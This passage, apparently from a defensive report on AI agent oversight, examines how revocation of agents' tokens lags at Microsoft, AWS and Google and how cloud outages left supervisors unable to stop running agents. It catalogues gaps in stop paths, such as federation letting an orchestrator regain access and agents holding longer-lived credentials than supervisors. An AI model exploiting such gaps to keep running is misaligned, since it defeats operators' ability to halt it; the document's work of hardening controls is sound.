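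Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services, and of the 740 it could inspect, only 33 supported CAE. It found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which starts and stops cloud resources, or in Azure's storage and secrets vault. Even when a service supports CAE, the application must request a CAE token, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own applications often requested ordinary ones.

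Continuous access evaluation (CAE) protects programs less than it protects people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for programs covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, and developers have to switch it on. It does not cover managed identities, the accounts that Azure creates and manages for programs running there, so an agent that uses one to read a database gets no benefit from CAE.

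The insurer's own policy server could not take part either, because ERNW found no public interface that lets other companies' services receive Entra's messages directly. But CAE builds on an open standard, the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, so an insurer with a different identity provider might be able to connect its server. *Agent Authenticator* uses the same framework to destroy an agent's keys when the identity provider ends the agent's session.

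CAE can even increase how long a stolen token works. Because Microsoft relies on messages to cut off access, it lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours, so a stolen one can work for more than a day if nothing triggers a message. ERNW found the longer lifetime at only 7 of the 33 services. An administrator can bring it back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

### How long a cloud takes to apply a change

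Nobody can revoke AWS's temporary credentials before they expire, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS checks the permissions of the agent's role each time the agent uses its credentials, so an administrator can cut off the agent's access by removing those permissions.

The new permissions take time to reach the data plane, which allows or denies each request. AWS puts the delay at several seconds or longer, and its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a few minutes.

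AWS also has a "Revoke active sessions" button, which an operator could easily mistake for a way to keep an agent out. It attaches a policy to the role that denies all actions to callers who took on the role before a cutoff about 30 seconds after the click. Anyone who takes on the role later is unaffected, as AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains. This works well against a thief who has copied credentials but cannot sign in again. The orchestration program, however, can obtain new credentials through federation without human help, so it could regain access within a minute. AWS does not discuss agents here, but this follows from how the button works. To keep the agent out, the supervisor has to deny the role all actions, which also stops every other program that uses it.

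The supervisor can use a narrower method if the insurer prepared for it. When a program takes on a role, it can carry a label called a source identity. Nobody can change the label afterwards, and it stays attached when the program uses that role to take on another. If the orchestrator and its sub-agents all carry the same label, the supervisor can block them all with one rule, without blocking other users of those roles.

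According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes two minutes to take effect, but may take seven minutes or longer. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes and may take hours, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one. Removing an agent from its group is therefore one of the slower ways to stop it, which is awkward for operators who manage agents through groups.

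A Google API key can also keep working after it is deleted. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon reports ten trials in which researchers at the security company Aikido deleted a key and kept sending three to five requests a second. The keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another, because the deletion had reached some servers but not others. Google's console meanwhile displayed a message that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google closed the report without a fix and, as Leon understands it, regards the delay as a known property of the system. These keys can give access to the Gemini models, so an operator who tries to stop an agent by deleting its model key might wait more than 20 minutes for the key to stop working.

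| Change | Time until it takes effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google service account key deleted | About 5 seconds, measured | Leon |
| Newer type of Gemini key deleted | About 1 minute, measured | Leon |
| Older type of Google API key deleted | 8 to 23 minutes, measured | Leon |
| Google Cloud policy changed | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | Google Cloud |
| Google group membership changed | Typically several minutes, possibly hours | Google Cloud |
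| AWS role policy changed | A few minutes | AWS |
| Entra account disabled, service with CAE | Up to 15 minutes | Microsoft |
| Entra account disabled, service without CAE | Up to 90 minutes | ERNW |
| Entra group membership changed | Up to one day | Microsoft |

The fast results for two of Google's credential types suggest that long delays are a design choice rather than a necessity at this scale. An operator can therefore shorten the delay by choosing a different type of credential before an emergency.

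### A token revoked after ten minutes

Suppose the insurer's orchestrator and two sub-agents read and answer customers' email through Microsoft Graph. Each program has its own account in Entra and its own 60-minute token. The orchestrator receives its token at 12:00, the first sub-agent at 12:05 and the second at 12:09. At 12:10 the supervisor sees that the programs are sending customers wrong answers and revokes their access.

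The table shows when each program loses access. It assumes that Microsoft's 15-minute upper limit for CAE, which Microsoft gives for users' accounts, also applies to programs. The last row describes a different identity provider, which issues reference tokens.

| What the supervisor disables, and how the service checks | Orchestrator | First sub-agent | Second sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator only, signature check | 13:00 | Keeps renewing | Keeps renewing |
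| Orchestrator only, CAE | By 12:25 | Keeps renewing | Keeps renewing |
| All three, signature check | 13:00 | 13:05 | 13:09 |
| All three, CAE | By 12:25 | By 12:25 | By 12:25 |
| All three, introspection at every request | Next request | Next request | Next request |

Without continuous access evaluation (CAE), the three programs keep their access for another 50, 55 and 59 minutes after the revocation. The last one can keep sending email for almost an hour after the supervisor thought she had stopped it. With CAE, all three lose access within 15 minutes, and perhaps within seconds.

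The first two rows show a mistake that faster checking cannot correct. If the supervisor disables only the orchestrator, the sub-agents renew their tokens from their own accounts and continue until they run out of work. To stop them, she needs to know that they exist and what names they run under. If they had instead obtained their tokens by exchanging the orchestrator's and could not renew them, they would stop at 13:05 and 13:09 whether or not she remembered them, or at 13:00 if the identity provider never let a sub-agent's token outlast its parent's. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes sub-agent credentials that expire unless the parent regularly proves that it is still running.

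Introspection stops an agent fastest, but only while the identity provider is working. If the provider went down at 12:09, the supervisor might not be able to record the revocation.

Another option is to issue tokens that permit a fixed number of operations. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends this, arguing that expiry times suit agents badly because agents work so fast. If each of the three tokens allowed 20 emails, the programs could send at most 60 in total before renewal, however slowly the revocation spread.

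### Work that no longer needs the token

Even instant revocation may not stop work the agent has already handed over. The insurer's agent, for example, may have queued a payment order before its token was revoked. The payment system would have checked the token when it accepted the order, and may not check it again before it pays.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses as its main example an agent that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with a provider. Even after the operator has cancelled the task and received confirmation, revoked the token, and seen the agent's process end, another program, a shared worker, can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. The operator could shut down the worker, but that might also interrupt legitimate work it is doing for someone else.

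Their protocol separates the decision to withdraw authority from its enforcement:

1. A central ledger marks the original authorisation as retired. From then on, nobody can issue or pass on new permissions under it. Zhu and Wang call this the cut.
2. Every system that can produce a real effect, such as a payment system, sets up a "fence". Once the fence is in place, the system rejects all requests that rest on the retired authorisation, including work that someone scheduled earlier.
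3. Each system lists the requests it accepted before its fence, and the ledger's operator matches every message sent between systems with a record of what became of it. Without this step, two systems could each report that they had nothing left to do while a message was still travelling between them.
4. Shared work may continue only if it switches, in one indivisible step, to another current authorisation that is sufficient without the retired one.
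5. A separate program examines the evidence and gives one of three verdicts: the authority has ended, it has not ended, or the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A timeout never counts as success.

Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, the protocol never certifies that authority has ended while it can still produce effects. They also built a working version and ran 17 test cases. In the most informative ones, a worker process scheduled an action, confirmed a cancellation, and then submitted the action anyway. The system accepted the late action in both cases where the operator only cancelled the task. It also accepted the action when the operator cancelled the task and made the cut but set up no fence. With both the cut and the fence, it rejected the action in both cases. The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the cut.

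All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A second program, written separately to check the records, confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

These tests show that the software follows the design and that the fence is what blocks a late action, but not how the protocol would perform with real providers. Everything ran locally, the "actions" were harmless entries in a file, and no request went to a cloud, an identity provider or a payment service. The proof assumes that the operator has a complete list of the systems its agent can reach, and that each system can set up a fence and report accurately. If a provider offers no fence and no way to learn what happened to a request, the verdict stays open. Zhu and Wang show that no outside observer could do better, because a finished request and one still waiting to take effect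 can look identical.

Because the insurer runs the payment system, it can add the most important safeguard for the claims agent itself. It could have the system check the agent's authorisation when a payment order arrives and again immediately before paying. When the outcome of a request is unknown, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* advises the operator to keep a record of the request and the authorisation behind it, because revocation prevents another attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first one succeeded.

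## What happens to agents and their operators when a provider goes down?

Shutting down a server, revoking a token and removing a role's permissions all require the provider's systems to be working. Two of the largest providers failed in autumn 2025, AWS on 19–20 October and Cloudflare on 18 November. Both companies published detailed reports that cover what happened to running work, administrators' sign-ins and the changes administrators tried to make. The reports don't mention agents, but one can infer from them how the insurer's agent and its supervisor would have fared.

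### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

The AWS outage began with an empty entry in DNS, the internet's directory, which turns names into network addresses. The entry was for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services rely, in the us-east-1 region in Northern Virginia. DynamoDB runs on a large and changing set of machines, so software updates its DNS entries all the time. A planning program regularly lists the machines to use, and three copies of another program put its plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of the copies (call them A and B) got in each other's way:

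1. Copy A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and started work. Unusual delays then held it up.
2. Copy B picked up a much newer plan and quickly applied it to every entry.
3. Copy A reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the newer plan with its own. It did not repeat its check, which by now was out of date.
4. Copy B cleared away plans that were many generations old. One of them was the plan that A had just applied, so the entry lost all its addresses.

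Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which two processes finish. None of the copies could repair the damage, so engineers had to correct the entry by hand. The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause 50 minutes later and restored the entry at 2:25 a.m., but follow-on failures lasted until 2:20 p.m.

Servers that were already running in the region stayed healthy throughout, but programs that relied on other services could still fail. Programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB until 2:25 a.m., and some could not until 2:40. Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of code on demand, returned errors on and off until the afternoon. An agent could have kept working all night if its loop ran on an ordinary server and it stored its records outside DynamoDB, while an agent built from Lambda functions would have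 stalled repeatedly.

An operator can build an agent to check a DynamoDB table for a "stop" entry before each step. This kind of stop button avoids the control plane, but in this outage DynamoDB's data plane failed too. An agent that could not read the table would have kept running (failed open) or stopped (failed closed), depending on how its operator had built it. AWS reports that only new connections failed, so an agent with a connection already open might have kept reading the table and finding no stop entry, while the supervisor's console could not connect to write one.

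Administrators had trouble signing in to AWS. From 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m., many sign-ins to its web console failed for staff with an IAM user, an account that exists in AWS itself. Staff who used IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, could not sign in if their company had set it up in Northern Virginia. Some sign-ins also failed in other regions, including those with the root credential, the master login of an AWS account, and those through an outside identity provider that used AWS's general sign-in address. An operator who kept the root credential for emergencies might have been unable to sign in with it during this outage.

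The Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials for roles, had errors in the region from 11:51 p.m. to 1:19 a.m. and again from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m. These errors could have disrupted an agent as much as its supervisor, since both may need fresh credentials. Some programs have a fallback for when they can't renew credentials. According to its source code on docs.rs, AWS's library for the Rust programming language extends the expiry time of credentials that a server received automatically if the service that supplies them is unavailable, and tries to renew them later.

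Customers also could not create, view or update AWS support cases from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that holds account data returned invalid responses, which caused the site to block legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but had not planned for invalid responses.

Permission changes are harder to reconstruct. AWS warned on its status page during the outage that "IAM updates" might have problems, ITWeb reported. In its closing notice, AWS dated the trouble with IAM and similar services to a period corresponding to 11:49 p.m. to 2:24 a.m. Pacific time, according to heise online's *Amazon Web Services* (2025). AWS has not published how many changes failed or how late the others took effect.

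The location of the fault mattered to customers everywhere because the single IAM control plane for all of AWS's commercial regions is in Northern Virginia. Each region checks requests against its own read-only copy of the permissions. According to AWS's guidance on IAM resilience, if a region loses contact with the control plane, customers may be unable to remove permissions, but programs in the region can keep requesting new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. Programs with long-term access keys can continue indefinitely. An agent in Sydney could therefore keep renewing its credentials for a whole day while nobody in the company could revoke its permissions. The October outage was much shorter and did not involve this kind of loss of contact.

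### Would a shutdown order have worked?

The insurer's stop button sends the cloud company a request to shut down a server. AWS does not say whether such requests failed that night, but its account of the outage gives good reason to think some did.

A system called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical machines that host customers' virtual servers. It holds a lease on each machine, a permission to act that expires unless the manager renews it by checking the machine's state every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB. They failed from 11:48 p.m., and leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Customers' servers kept running, but according to AWS, a machine without a lease needed a new one before any server on it could change state again.

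Because shutting down is a change of state, an order to shut down a server on a machine without a lease would probably have had no effect until the machine had a lease again, which could have taken until 5:28 a.m. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25, the manager tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the manager's own machines, which cleared the queues.

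However, at least some terminations had gone through by 5:28, when AWS began to update the network settings of servers "terminated during the event". Because the leases expired gradually, an order to terminate a server probably had a better chance of working at midnight than at two. From 7:04 a.m., with the leases restored, servers inside Lambda were terminated after failing health checks, which suggests that termination was working again.

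In *EC2 Instance Stuck in "Stopping" State after AWS Issue Last Night (MST)*, a post about a different AWS fault in May 2026, AWS customer Timm (2026) describes a server that did not respond to a stop command or a forced stop. Timm then tried to terminate it, and more than an hour later the console still showed it as shutting down. This is one person's account, and the server had already become unresponsive, so it was not a case of a healthy program failing to stop. But an operator whose agent ran on a server in that state could not have told from the console whether the agent was still working.

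Ending the agent's program from inside the server does not require a lease, so a technician who could log in directly should have been able to do it at any time that night, whatever AWS's systems recorded about the server.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), traces the outage to a change engineers made to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. Cloudflare queries the database to build a file for its Bot Management product, which scores how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. The file contains the traits, or "features", that the scoring model uses, and Cloudflare rebuilds it every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network. After the change, the query could see a second set of tables and returned duplicate rows. The file grew from about 60 features to more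 than 200, the limit in the software that handles customers' traffic, and the software crashed when it read the file.

Visitors to many sites behind Cloudflare saw error pages from about 11:20. At first the failures came and went because engineers were changing the database part by part, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one. According to ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), a site might load at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and load again at 11:45. A supervisor who kept pressing "stop" might have got through then. The pattern also misled Cloudflare's engineers into suspecting an attack, especially as the company's status page, which runs on other infrastructure, happened to go down too. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and distributed a good one at 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

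The outage also hit Cloudflare Access, which companies put in front of internal applications to check who is signing in. From the start of the outage until 13:05, most people who tried to sign in got an error page and never reached the application, so the check failed closed. Existing sessions kept working. Changes to Access settings either failed or spread very slowly. An administrator who tried to block someone during those hours could therefore have seen the change fail while that person's session continued. Prince does not describe such a case, but the facts he gives imply that it was possible.

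Customers change their Cloudflare settings in a web dashboard. The dashboard mostly worked, but its login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile would not load. Most people who were not already logged in could not log in from 11:30 to 13:10. They had trouble again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard.

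Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one, and the same file affected the two groups differently. On the newer version, requests that needed a bot score ended in errors. The older version produced no errors but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore blocked large numbers of real people, while customers who did not use the scores saw no effect.

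Cloudflare's repair work cut off another means of access. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that engineers switched off WARP, Cloudflare's private network service for users' devices, in London while they looked for the fault. A supervisor there who used WARP to reach her company's systems would have lost that connection.

ThousandEyes, which measures network traffic, saw some customers manage to redirect their DNS entries from Cloudflare to their own servers from about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. The social network X did so at about 13:40. Its site became reachable again, although the delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Companies that switched lost Cloudflare's filtering. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for firms that had improvised in this way, including who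 had approved the DNS changes and whether anyone had set up new tunnels "just for now". A forgotten emergency tunnel to an agent's control panel would leave an unmonitored way in.

### Work that outlasts the means of changing it

| Question | AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did running work continue? | Running servers stayed healthy. Programs that needed DynamoDB or Lambda had errors. | Existing Access sessions continued. Many websites returned errors. |
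| Could administrators sign in? | Many console sign-ins failed for 1 h 34 min, some of them outside the region. | Most people could not log in to the dashboard for 1 h 40 min. Logins had trouble for another 50 min later. |
| Did changes take effect? | AWS warned of problems with permission changes. Some shutdown orders probably had no effect (inferred). | Changes to Access settings failed or spread very slowly. Some customers redirected their DNS. |
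| Could customers get help? | Nobody could open a support case for 2 h 52 min. | Not reported |

In both outages, running work could continue after administrators lost access to the controls. The technology publication BTW Media also notes that an AWS server can keep processing while the interface for replacing it is unavailable. AWS designed its system to work this way. The Access sessions that survived at Cloudflare did so because of a similar arrangement, in which users who have passed the sign-in check do not have to pass it again for every request.

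OpenAI (2025) reported that on 18 November, from about 11:30 to 14:40 UTC, some users could not open its websites because of a faulty configuration at a networking provider. OpenAI does not name the provider, but the times match Cloudflare's outage. One of the sites was platform.openai.com, where developers manage their accounts and API keys. API traffic stayed healthy, so an agent using an OpenAI model could have kept working for about three hours while its operator could not open the page for deleting its key. According to IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic listed only its chat site, claude.ai, as affected that day and also blamed an outside vendor.

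IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2026) records a similar failure on 21 July 2026, this time lasting 27 minutes. OpenAI customers lost access to login, organisation management and the dashboard on its API platform. OpenAI's updates mention no problems with API calls.

A supervisor who is already signed in when an outage starts can keep working at first, but may be logged out before it ends. When the vendor that handles some of OpenAI's sign-ins failed for about 45 minutes on 1 April 2025, nobody could log in, and people whose refresh tokens expired in that time were logged out, according to OpenAI's *Login Issues Impacting Some Users* (2025). Agents' credentials expire too, so if the service that renews credentials for both agents and supervisors goes down, whichever has the longer-lived credential keeps access longer. If the insurer gives its agent credentials for 12 hours and its supervisors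 sessions of one hour, the supervisors will lose access before the agent does.

Both providers also had a check that gave a wrong answer instead of no answer. AWS's support site received invalid account data, and Cloudflare's older software rated every visitor a bot. A rule that a check should fail open or fail closed does not cover this, because it applies only when the system notices that the check has failed. An agent's approval step could fail the same way if the service behind it mistakenly returned "approved" for every request.

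### What the insurer's supervisor could have done

Suppose the insurer's orchestration program had run on an AWS server in Northern Virginia, and the agent had begun to propose duplicate payments an hour into the October outage. The server would have been healthy, so if the AI lab's service and the tunnel were also working, the agent could still have chosen its next steps and sent payment orders. But the supervisor might have been unable to sign in, and even if she reached the stop button, the shutdown order might have waited hours for a lease.

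Her next safeguard would have been the claims handlers who approve payments in chat, but the outage disrupted Slack, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). If the insurer used Slack, an approval step that blocks payments when it fails would have held back the duplicates too, while one that lets payments through would have paid them without review.

An insurer with its server in Sydney would have been better off. The outage started at 5:48 on a Monday afternoon, Sydney time, and AWS reported no trouble with servers in that region. Anyone who could sign in should have been able to shut down a Sydney server, but removing the permissions of the agent's role depended on the Northern Virginia region. The supervisor might normally prefer to remove the permissions, since this also covers copies of the program elsewhere, but that evening shutting down the server was the better choice.

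In the Cloudflare outage, the supervisor would have been unable to reach her own console because it sits behind the CDN. She would have seen an error page on the newer software, or been blocked as a bot by a rule on the older software. The console, the cloud's control plane and the agent's server would all have been working. She could have shut down the agent's server through the cloud company's console if she had an account there and knew which server to stop. She could also have told the claims handlers in chat to reject everything.

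The agent could have kept paying during that outage only if its tunnel had stayed up. Otherwise, the payments would have stopped without her intervention. Anthropic's tunnels, which run over Cloudflare's network, did not exist in November 2025, and Prince does not list Cloudflare's tunnel service among the affected products.

In both outages, a technician could still have prevented new payments by shutting down the tunnel's connector program inside the insurer's network.

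### Outages that stop the agent too

An outage at the AI lab usually halts the agent too. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5* (2025) records a fault affecting three models on 20 November 2025, two days after the Cloudflare outage. Errors ended at 10:14 UTC on Sonnet 4.5 and at 11:55 on Sonnet 4. On 23 November 2026, all of Anthropic's current models had elevated errors for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The incident also affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. BTW Media reported that an OpenAI incident in July 2026 affected twelve parts of the company's API and four parts of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI worked on the repair with an infrastructure company that it did not name.

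An operator cannot rely on such failures to stop an agent. "Elevated errors" means that some requests still succeed, so an agent that retries may only slow down. If the program keeps retrying, the agent will resume work as soon as the lab repairs the fault, without any decision by the operator. In the November 2026 incident, Anthropic implemented a fix within 18 minutes of announcing the problem.

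Other agents would have stopped because of where they ran or which data they used. For about an hour and a half during the AWS outage, customers in every region could not use IAM user credentials to query Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, because a defect made it look up user groups in Northern Virginia. Some Redshift clusters in Northern Virginia, the groups of machines that hold a customer's data, were unavailable for much longer. The credentials on their machines had expired, and AWS's automation tried to replace the machines when no new servers would start. AWS restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the outage began. An agent that needed data from one of these clusters would have been cut off until the cluster was restored, even if the agent's own server never had a fault.

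A long halt also leaves a backlog. The part of Lambda that reads one kind of message queue failed during the outage and did not recover by itself. AWS restored it at 4:40 a.m. and had processed all the waiting messages by 6:00. A claims agent that received its work through such a queue would have proposed no payments for hours, then sent claims handlers many proposals at about the same time. ThousandEyes advises companies to check after an outage that their data is consistent and that any safety measures they changed by hand are back in place. If an agent was misbehaving before the outage, its supervisor would also have to empty the queue or block the payments before the service came back.

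## Why can two separate providers fail together?

After an outage like Cloudflare's in November 2025, the insurer might give its supervisor a second way to stop the agent, through another company's service. This won't help if the second service fails along with the first, which can happen when both rely on the same component, called a shared dependency. Three outages in 2025 show how easily a customer can overlook a shared dependency.

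### Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud's permission system stopped issuing access tokens in more than 40 locations. Huston and Zhang (2026) count 26 core Google Cloud services that failed as a result in *The Internet Runs on Names*. Cloudflare's products began to fail too, because many of them keep their settings and users' identities in Workers KV, a data store that relied partly on an outside cloud company. Cloudflare keeps copies of recently used entries in its own network, but the central store depended on that company. Hartman and Desai (2025) do not name it in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, but Huston and Zhang identify it as Google.

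For 2 hours and 28 minutes, about 90 per cent of requests to Workers KV failed. Cloudflare Access, the sign-in check for internal applications, could not look up people's identities, so it rejected every login by a person. Logins with a service token, a credential meant for programs, kept working. Hartman and Desai do not discuss agents, but an agent with a service token would have kept its access to applications that its supervisor could not open.

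Administrators normally have several ways to sign in to Cloudflare's dashboard. That day they all failed:

- Passwords failed because the login page needs the Turnstile test.
- Sign-in with a Google account failed because it needs Workers KV.
- Companies' own single sign-on failed because it goes through Access.

Turnstile and Access also need Workers KV, so having a second sign-in method as a backup did not help administrators. Most people who were already signed in could not use the dashboard either. Cloudflare's API still worked, which would have helped an administrator who had an API token and knew how to use it. An emergency override for disconnecting devices from the WARP private network was unavailable because it also relied on Workers KV.

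Some agents would have stopped along with the controls. Every request to Workers AI, where customers run models, failed. Up to 97 per cent of requests to AI Gateway, which forwards customers' requests to models, also failed. An agent that called its model directly would have avoided the AI Gateway failures.

### Why Cloudflare had only one supplier

Cloudflare had built Workers KV to survive this kind of failure. Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that the service started in 2018 with storage from two outside companies. It wrote every entry to both, so either could serve requests if the other failed.

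The two companies' systems had different limits, interfaces and ways of failing, and Cloudflare struggled to keep the copies identical. One supplier also had frequent errors. In early 2025, Cloudflare moved to a single supplier while it developed its own storage. It knew this increased the risk, but judged the simpler system worth it for a limited time. The remaining supplier had its outage that June.

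Cloudflare could not simply switch the former supplier back on, because it had dismantled the connection and the old code no longer worked with the rest of the system. An unused backup can stop working in this way without anyone noticing until they need it.

In the new design, Cloudflare keeps all the data in its own databases, with three copies of each, and uses outside storage as a second store. A write succeeds as soon as either store confirms it. Reads go to both stores, and if the results differ, a background process replaces the older value with the newer one. Another process continuously searches for differences that no read has revealed.

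Cloudflare wants to eventually stop using outside storage. Workers KV would then survive any outage at Google but depend entirely on Cloudflare, whose faulty file caused the November outage.

### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Products from a single company can also look more separate than they are. A customer may rent servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, sign staff in through Entra ID and manage both in web portals. In October 2025, all of these relied to some extent on Azure Front Door, Microsoft's CDN, which failed twice that month.

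*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) traces the failure on 9 October to faulty settings data that a software defect had produced two days earlier. A protection system had stopped the data from spreading. Engineers then bypassed that system while cleaning up the data by hand, so the data reached more servers and crashed some of them, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft's status messages warned that users might be unable to open the Microsoft 365 admin centre or use Entra to reach other Microsoft 365 services (IsDown, *Users may be unable to access the admin center*, 2025). Redmondmag (2025) reported that Microsoft's health status page was slow to update, and advised cloud companies not to host such pages on their own services.

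Around noon UTC, Microsoft rerouted its management portals to bypass Front Door. At 19:39, with Front Door working again, it began routing them back. Four minutes later the portals failed again, and the last recovered at 23:59, according to the timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025). Customers' running resources were unaffected, and customers could still manage them through the API, according to a Microsoft notice in Missouri S&T's *Azure services degraded* (2025). An agent on Azure could therefore have kept working that evening while a supervisor who knew how to use only the portal could not reach the agent's server.

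The failure on 29 October was worldwide and lasted more than eight hours. Front Door again produced faulty data when two versions of its control plane processed customers' settings changes. This time the servers crashed only after a delay, so the data passed every health check and spread everywhere. Front Door had also saved the data as the "last known good" configuration, the version it uses for automatic recovery. ThousandEyes (2025) pointed out that copies of a service in several regions offered no protection, because the faulty configuration affected servers across the whole network. Each crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' settings, which took about four and a half hours.

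Microsoft's list of affected services included Entra's identity and access management and its interface for managing users, according to Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025). An administrator might therefore have had trouble disabling an agent's account. UWM's *Outage Details* (2025) adds that security policies in Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps might not have applied as expected. TechRadar's *Microsoft down?* reported that Microsoft suggested command-line tools to customers who could not open the Azure portal.

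The Azure outage also affected other companies' products through single sign-on. John Snyder, who runs the IT company Net Friends, said in CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* that the sales and marketing teams could not log in to HubSpot because they signed in through Microsoft. Staff had not expected the outage to affect HubSpot. If Net Friends had been running an agent on HubSpot's Breeze, those teams could not have logged in to pause it, even though HubSpot was working.

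Microsoft then blocked changes to Front Door settings until 5 November while it added safeguards. During that week, an operator could not have cut off an agent by changing a Front Door rule. After lifting the block, Microsoft rolled out changes more cautiously. In December 2025 a change took about 45 minutes to reach every server, compared with 5 to 10 minutes before the outages, although Microsoft expected to shorten this in January.

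### WorkOS, 20 October 2025

WorkOS sells sign-in services to software companies, which build them into their own products. The insurer could depend on WorkOS without having heard of it. For example, the company behind the insurer's chat service might use WorkOS to sign in claims handlers.

WorkOS's *Service disruption on October 20, 2025* (2025) describes how an AWS outage that morning disrupted two of the company's products. Half of the requests to its single sign-on product failed because a program could not obtain the credentials for WorkOS's database. AuthKit, its product for login pages, failed completely. It ran at another hosting company that was hit by the same outage, and WorkOS had set it up in only one of that company's regions.

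Both products recovered at 09:20 UTC. AuthKit failed again at 18:55, this time because a supplier of feature flags, which are remote switches that turn parts of a program on or off, was still recovering from the AWS outage. WorkOS's software waited for responses that the supplier did not send, and the login pages timed out. At the peak, about 70 per cent of requests to AuthKit, the dashboard and the admin portal failed. People who were already signed in to AuthKit could continue and renew their sessions.

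The hosting company had problems at the same time, so WorkOS's engineers blamed it first. Moving AuthKit to another region did not help, and their monitoring data was incomplete. They found the real cause at 23:43, nearly five hours after the failure began. The fix was ready 22 minutes later, but the hosting company's problems delayed its release until 01:50. By then, according to AWS's timeline, the original outage had been over for four and a half hours.

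Until WorkOS changed its software, a failure at its feature-flag supplier could prevent people from signing in. Few operators would think to include such a supplier in their stop path. WorkOS had learned about another hidden dependency two months earlier, when an overloaded link between a network provider and its cloud host disrupted sign-ins for two hours, according to its *Elevated Platform Errors* (2025).

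### How much a shared failure matters

A calculation shows why even a small overlap between providers matters. The insurer's stop path consists of five systems, from the CDN to the cloud's control plane. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five work at once for 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 per cent, of the time. The supervisor cannot use the stop path for the remaining 0.5 per cent, about 44 hours a year.

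Suppose the insurer builds a second stop path of the same quality from five entirely different systems. The chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.00499 × 0.00499, or about 0.0025 per cent, which is 13 minutes a year.

If a shared component causes 10 per cent of each path's 44 hours of downtime a year, it takes down both paths at once for 4.4 hours. The other 90 per cent overlaps only by chance, which adds about 11 minutes. In total, both paths are down together for about 4.5 hours a year, roughly 21 times as long as if they were fully independent.

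| Stop paths (assumed figures) | Time per year when none works |
|---|---|
| One path | 44 hours |
| Two paths, no shared failures | 13 minutes |
| Two paths, 1% of failures shared | 39 minutes |
| Two paths, 10% of failures shared | 4.5 hours |
| Three paths, 10% of failures shared by all | 4.4 hours |

A third path barely helps if it relies on the same component as the other two. The insurer would gain far more by finding that component and removing it from one of the paths.

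The assumption of 99.9 per cent allows each system almost nine hours of failure a year. This is not too pessimistic, since Front Door's failure on 29 October alone lasted more than eight hours, and AuthKit's two failures on 20 October lasted nearly nine and a half hours in total. The 10 per cent is only an illustration. Huston and Zhang write that nobody has measured the full extent of hidden dependencies between providers. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is no more likely to need the stop button during an outage than at other times. If an agent misbehaves because its tools are returning errors, she may need the button most during an outage, when it is least likely to work.

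### How concentrated the providers are

Two providers are more likely to share a supplier if there are few suppliers to choose from. The available figures for the cloud and for CDNs measure different things. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of companies' spending on cloud infrastructure, such as rented computers and storage. For CDNs, *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (W3Techs, 2026) counts websites that use a reverse proxy, a server that receives a site's traffic on its behalf. W3Techs (2026) published a newer count in September.

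In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 public MCP servers, which provide tools to agents. Sohail then looked up whose network each of the 76 servers that accepted a connection was on.

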